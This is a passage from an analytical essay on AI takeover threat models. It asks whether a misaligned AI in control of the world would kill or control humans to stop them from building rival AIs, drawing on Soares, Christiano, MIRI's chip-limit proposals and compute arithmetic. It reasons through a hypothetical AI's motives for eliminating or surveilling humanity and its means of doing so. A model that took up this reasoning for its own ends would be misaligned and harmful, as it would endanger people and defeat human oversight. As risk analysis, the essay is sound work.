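In each case, people who held the knowledge survived somewhere else. The dismissed chemists were training Americans while their old departments declined. Cambodia had foreign advisers. Iran could turn to Russia, where at least three of the eleven scientists had earned their doctorates. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* lists Russian expertise among the reasons to doubt that Israel can destroy that know-how. If the experts were gone everywhere, no country could hire replacements from abroad or send students there, and recovery would probably take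 longer than it did in any of these countries.

No government in these cases tried to remove everyone who might learn the subject from books. The Nazis left most German scientists in their jobs, and Israel killed senior people but not the physics students who might replace them. Even the Khmer Rouge left survivors who could read. Removing only the world's leading AI engineers would leave millions of programmers with papers, code and stored models, and none of these cases shows how well those programmers would do without teachers.

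Waldinger estimated what happens when a department loses a modest share of its scientists and can still hire more, so his figures can't be extrapolated to losses among experts worldwide. Losing 10% of the world's experts would leave departments fewer people to hire, and losing all of them would leave nobody. The damage might therefore grow much faster than the number of people lost, or it might level off if beginners could teach themselves from the record. Henrich's model of how small groups lose skills suggests that the damage would grow faster, but only for skills that people must learn from one another.

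The German studies also measured new research, whereas premise 3 is about rebuilding something that already exists. A chemistry department that no longer attracts the best chemists can still make the compounds in the textbook. Anyone planning to remove the experts worldwide, whether a government or an AI, would therefore have to guess how much of the skill would disappear with them and how long newcomers would need to regain it.

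## Whether stopping human-built rivals requires removing or controlling people

A misaligned AI that had taken control of the world might have a reason to remove people. The people who built it could build a rival, meaning another AI that might be able to challenge it. If nobody can erase the knowledge of machine learning, people could keep building rivals for as long as they were free to use that knowledge.

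An AI can have reasons in this sense without having feelings. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, prefers the word "aim" in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. By this he means that a system calculates and chooses plans that lead to a result, as the chess computer Deep Blue did to reach checkmate.

### Who gives the rival-AI reason

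Writers who expect a misaligned AI to kill people often give its demand for resources as the reason. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no interest in people would still have uses for the things that keep them alive. It could burn plants and animals for fuel, or surround the sun to collect its energy, which would freeze the Earth. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compare our position with that of orangutans, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). People cut down orangutans' forests because they want the land, not because they hate orangutans. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that very capable AIs would rearrange the world for their own purposes "and we die as a side effect".

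Karnofsky mentions two other reasons in the summary of his essay. An AI will probably do better at whatever it is aiming for if nobody can switch it off, and better still if it controls the whole world.

Soares gives the risk of a rival AI as a reason for a superintelligence to kill people. He presents it separately from the argument about resources and thinks either would be enough. Humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another "if left unchecked". People might be no match for the first one, but a second superintelligence could be. The first AI could try to make everything it owns robust against whatever people might build, but Soares thinks killing them would probably be easier. In a footnote, he says it also sounds much easier than building a monitoring system that catches every attempt while people try to evade it. He notes that people have probably made this argument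 many times in online comments.

Of the reasons a misaligned AI might have to kill people, only stopping them from building rivals depends on whether they know how to build AI. An AI that wanted the sun's energy would have the same reason to take it from people who had never heard of machine learning. An AI trying to avoid being switched off would have to deal with anyone who could reach its power supply, whether or not they could train a model. The evidence about papers, experts and lost skills is therefore irrelevant to most of the case for expecting a misaligned AI to kill people.

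That argument also assumes that one AI is in charge, as a commenter on Soares's essay pointed out. If several AIs shared power, each would already have rivals, and one more built by humans might make little difference. Language models can already write training code and run experiments, so even an AI that had killed everyone would have to stop other AIs from building a competitor. To do that, it would need control of the world's computers, which would also give it most of what it needed to stop people from building one.

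### Killing people or watching them

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied beneath Soares's essay. He thinks an AI takeover would have something like a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he thinks Soares makes the wrong case for expecting this. By his estimate, a powerful AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. Even a moderately advanced civilisation, he argues, could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion. For comparison, he puts a trillionth of humanity's own resources at about $100 a year.

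Another commenter suggested, more specifically, that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human being, and claimed that they would use little energy compared with people's own bodies. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use roughly 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> watts. Even if the police used ten times as much, they would take about 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup> (a fiftieth of a trillionth) of the sun's output, which is about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. For an AI that had spread through the solar system, Christiano's estimate looks about right.

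A newer AI still confined to Earth could not run the same arrangement, because the police would need more than twice the electricity that the world's power stations produce, which is about 3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> watts on average. Stopping people from building AI would not require watching them this closely, but the example shows that the burden of monitoring depends on how far the AI has already expanded. Christiano allows for this, since one of his main reasons for expecting deaths is that a weak AI might find it hard to be sure that humans were not a threat without killing them.

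A weak AI would also have reasons to keep people alive, since it would probably need them to run power stations and make chips. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have almost no use for human help, noting that a human and a chess program playing together now do worse than the program alone. They may well be right about a superintelligence, but the possibility that people will build a rival gives an AI the most reason to act against them before it becomes that powerful, when it might still depend on human workers.

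Soares answered that his essay was about an AI that did not care about people at all. Such an AI would kill people if doing so took even slightly fewer resources than watching them and nothing else mattered. Christiano had already argued that when so few resources are involved, even a slight preference for keeping people alive, or for killing them, would outweigh the resources. He thinks AIs could easily end up with such a preference, because values seem to form in messy ways. Soares thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts, is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem.

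So the two men mostly disagree about what an AI would care about, and evidence about the persistence of knowledge can't settle that. Neither says that killing people would be the only way to stop them from building rival AIs. Soares says it would be easier than monitoring them, which is a weaker claim than the original argument's claim that the AI has no other option.

*A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"* raises a similar objection to *The Problem*, a summary of MIRI's views. It points out that people build fences instead of killing every large animal, and make treaties instead of destroying every possible enemy. It argues that a superintelligence should be able to find even better ways to contain a threat. But people have also wiped out smallpox and killed all the wolves in Britain. These comparisons show that a stronger party can often contain a weaker one, but not whether a misaligned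 AI would choose to contain people or eliminate them. The fence comparison is also limited because animals can't build something more dangerous than themselves, while people might be able to build a rival AI.

### Knowledge without hardware

In full, premise 3 is that people can rebuild AI if they have the knowledge, chips, electricity, data, a working organisation and the freedom to use them. Taking away any one of these is enough to stop them. Nobody can take away the knowledge, which is a reason to take away something else.

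Chips are the obvious thing to control. In *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that only a few companies made chips suitable for advanced AI in 2025, and that all of them depended on machines sold only by the Dutch company ASML. They think governments could use this dependence to cut off the supply of chips, and that most people would hardly notice because their laptops would be left alone. They warn that the opportunity won't last, since other companies are trying to open more factories.

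Power consumption would give away a frontier AI project but not a small one. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, also part of the supplement, argues that governments could probably find and monitor every relevant data centre as long as training a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. That much power usually arrives through overhead lines, and burying them is slow, expensive and hard to hide. Sixteen H100s need only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful electric shower.

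Large projects also need an organisation to pay hundreds of people, order equipment and settle arguments about what to try next, which is difficult to do in secret. An authority that prevented large secret organisations would stop most attempts to build frontier AI, even if every engineer still knew how to build it.

An AI in control of the world might unintentionally cut off people's access to hardware by taking chip factories, data centres and power stations for its own purposes. The more of these it took, the less able people would be to build a rival, and the less reason it would have to kill them to prevent one. They might still starve or freeze because of what it took, but they would then die for the reason Soares gives first, not because they knew about machine learning.

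Closing the factories would not recall the millions of AI chips that manufacturers have already sold. Someone who wanted sixteen would need only one in every 6,250 chips from a 100,000-chip data centre.

Better methods could also replace some of the missing hardware. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that if one country banned new data centres, AI companies would put the money and staff into improving their algorithms instead, because their goal is superintelligence. ControlAI campaigns for a direct ban on superintelligence, so it has an interest in showing that partial measures fail. Its prediction is still reasonable for companies that keep their staff, money and existing data centres, but it doesn't cover people who have lost all three.

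### How far better methods stretch the same chips

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), put it at about threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume. A researcher at MIRI has estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute that later developers need to match a capability somebody else has already reached.

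The two figures can both be right, because developers who are catching up have advantages the leaders lacked. They know the result is possible and roughly how someone achieved it, and they can often train on a stronger model's answers. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 within six months on what may have been an eleventh of the compute, whereas even a 60-fold reduction in compute per year would be only about eightfold over six months.

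To see what the rates imply, consider a group with sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft agreement would allow outside monitored facilities. Each chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the usual training format, and engineers might get 40% of that in practice. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the group can do

16 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>

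operations in a year. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, twenty times as many, and GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or 330 times as many. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a model that is R times out of reach comes within reach after ln R / ln g years.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Wait before a year's training could match DeepSeek-R1 | Wait before a year's training could match GPT-5 |
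|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 years | 5.3 years |
| 16 times | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 9 months | 1.4 years |

The real waits would be longer. Sixteen chips don't have enough memory to train a model as large as R1 in the usual way, so the group would need methods that made models smaller as well as methods that trained them with less computing power. It would also have no computing power to spare for failed attempts. But even at the slowest rate, a limit that looks strict today would allow a model like GPT-5 within about six years, including the year of training.

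None of these models would rival an AI that had taken over the world. To build a rival, the group would have to catch up with a system that had far more chips and could use the same improvements, or better ones. If only the most capable AI can win, the group might fall further behind every year even as its models improved. Soares's argument holds only if a late starter could become dangerous once it passed some fixed level of ability, however far ahead the leader was. Nobody knows whether such a level exists. A human government has more reason to worry about it than such an AI would, because the government is trying to prevent the first superintelligence and has none of its own.

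### Whether progress would continue without laboratories

All these rates come from years when the industry was hiring more people and buying more chips. Researchers found many of the improvements by running large numbers of experiments, and they could test the promising ones at full size. Without their laboratories, they would have far fewer chips for experiments and tests. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that algorithmic progress still comes mainly from human research and engineering, and that companies pay so much for the necessary skills because they are rare. If they are right, removing the laboratories would slow progress a great deal even if every paper survived.

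The highest rates seem the least likely to continue, because catching up is easier with a frontier model to learn from. Survivors could still learn from the open-weight models they had saved, but those models would not improve. Once the survivors had matched them, any further progress would require new research.

Saved models might help with that research too. AI agents can already improve the training code for small models, although those in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment abandoned ambitious ideas too early. The usefulness of such agents to survivors would depend on how good the best saved model was and how many chips they could spare to run it.

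The chips would not last forever, either. If one in ten failed each year and nobody could replace them, computing power would halve in less than seven years and fall to about an eighth of its original level after twenty. But methods would have to improve by only 11% a year to make up for the failures, since 1/0.9 is about 1.11, and that is very slow compared with a factor of three. Denying people new chips would therefore reduce their capacity only if research almost stopped, or if someone also took away the chips they had.

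### What a thousand survivors could do

Suppose a million people have the skill to build AI and someone removes 99.9% of them. The thousand who remain might still be enough to build it. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and 31 wrote OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could do the main training of a model like Llama 3. In theory, a thousand people could form more than thirty teams the size of GPT-3's.

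The figure of a million probably includes people with quite modest skills. Scher and colleagues give a far lower estimate for frontier research. If the true number is 10,000, removing the same share would leave ten people. Author lists also leave out most of the work that goes into a model, because they rarely include the people who build the data centre, make the chips and write the underlying software.

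The survivors would also have to find one another, whereas a real team begins with an employer, a building and colleagues who already know who is good at what. If there were a thousand survivors among eight billion people, there would be one for every eight million, and a team of thirty would have to come from a population of about 240 million. They would presumably have to find one another without attracting the attention of whoever had removed the others.

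A small group may also lack a skill it needs. Suppose a project requires five specialities, and each survivor has a 1% chance of having any particular one. A thousand survivors would almost certainly have all five among them. Among a hundred, the chance that at least one person has a given speciality is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, and the chance that the group has all five is about 0.63<sup>5</sup>, or 10%. So removing 99.99% of people instead of 99.9% would do much more damage than one would expect from the change in the number of survivors. If the thousand were split into ten equal groups that couldn't communicate, each group would have the same 10% chance.

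If Henrich's model applies to the judgement that engineers have never written down, even a thousand people who all learned from one another might gradually lose some of it.

However, survivors could teach others, which a headcount of skilled people does not account for. If every skilled person trained one more each year, a thousand would become about a million in ten years. Other people could learn from textbooks and saved models without an expert. They would learn more slowly, and the first of them might never become as good as the experts who were gone, but the number of skilled people would rise again.

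Anyone who tried to end the capacity by removing experts would therefore still have to watch everyone else indefinitely, in case somebody learned. If they could do that successfully, they could have watched the experts too instead of removing them, and if they couldn't, removing the experts would only delay the capacity's return. Having fewer skilled people would make the watching easier, especially in the first few years, but it would still be necessary.

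Removal avoids this problem only if nobody is left, which is the kind of removal Soares has in mind. It would include farmers and children who had never used a computer, since some of them might otherwise learn to build AI. The number of experts and the difficulty of tacit knowledge would then make no difference. The AI would have to choose between killing everyone and keeping people under some form of control.

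### Ways of controlling people who remain alive

The original argument concluded that the people must be removed *or controlled*. Control can include watching for attempts to build AI, restricting hardware, or changing what people want. All of these keep people alive, but they differ greatly in how much freedom they allow. Yudkowsky and Soares think chip controls could go almost unnoticed, but people would notice several police officers for every person. In the discussion under his essay, Soares mentions a future in which humanity is confined to the solar system and held forever at a low level of technology. He thinks it unlikely, and most people would regard it as a catastrophe, but it would keep humans alive while preventing them from building rivals.

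Changing what people want might need the least enforcement. Wilson's penny-farthings disappeared although anyone could still have built one, and people who had no wish to build AI would not need watching. The number of people who would have to agree depends on what building AI requires. If building a rival takes 100,000 chips and an organisation of hundreds, the project fails when most of the people it needs refuse to help, but if one person with sixteen chips could do it, almost everyone would have to agree. Better algorithms reduce the chips and people needed, so they make persuasion less reliable, just as they weaken limits on hardware.

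Human proposals to stop the development of superintelligence give some idea of what control would involve. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* endorses limits on how many advanced chips a person may own, as does the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI. The supplement also defends a ban on research, on the ground that further breakthroughs might make it effectively impossible to stop people from building superintelligence.

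A limit on chips would not be enough by itself, because regulators would have to lower it as fast as methods improved to keep the same models out of reach. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a limit of sixteen chips would have to fall to about five after one year and about one after two and a half. At 60 times a year, it would have to drop below a single chip in about eight months. Regulators would soon be confiscating ordinary gaming computers. A ban on research would keep the original limit useful for longer, but it would mean telling scientists what they may not study.

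The ban would be a serious restriction, but most people have never wanted to do what it would forbid. It would mainly affect the researchers who can advance the frontier, and they could still do other work. They would also keep their knowledge, since the ban would only try to prevent new discoveries. It would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper. But testing whether the idea improves a large model still takes hardware that inspectors could look for.

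Aaron Scher, who presented the proposal in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares it with existing treaties. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to get them and kept the right to use nuclear power. Other agreements ban biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer. He says these agreements show that countries have done similar things before, at least to some extent, but warns his audience not to treat the proposal as normal.

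The warning is justified. Manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs, whereas a company that gave up frontier AI would have nothing equally capable to sell. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. MIRI's draft treaty would have inspectors, and data centres are easier to find than laboratories growing bacteria. But no government has adopted the draft, so the case that it would work still rests on analogy.

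Soares's view that killing would be easier than monitoring is compatible with his hope that governments could stop AI development by monitoring chips, because governments want people to stay alive and a completely indifferent AI would not. But if ordinary officials could enforce such limits, even for a few decades, a superintelligence presumably could too. It would probably find the job easier than a group of governments would, because the hardest part of MIRI's proposal is getting the United States, China and other countries to agree and then to trust one another. An AI that already controlled the world would not need anyone's agreement.
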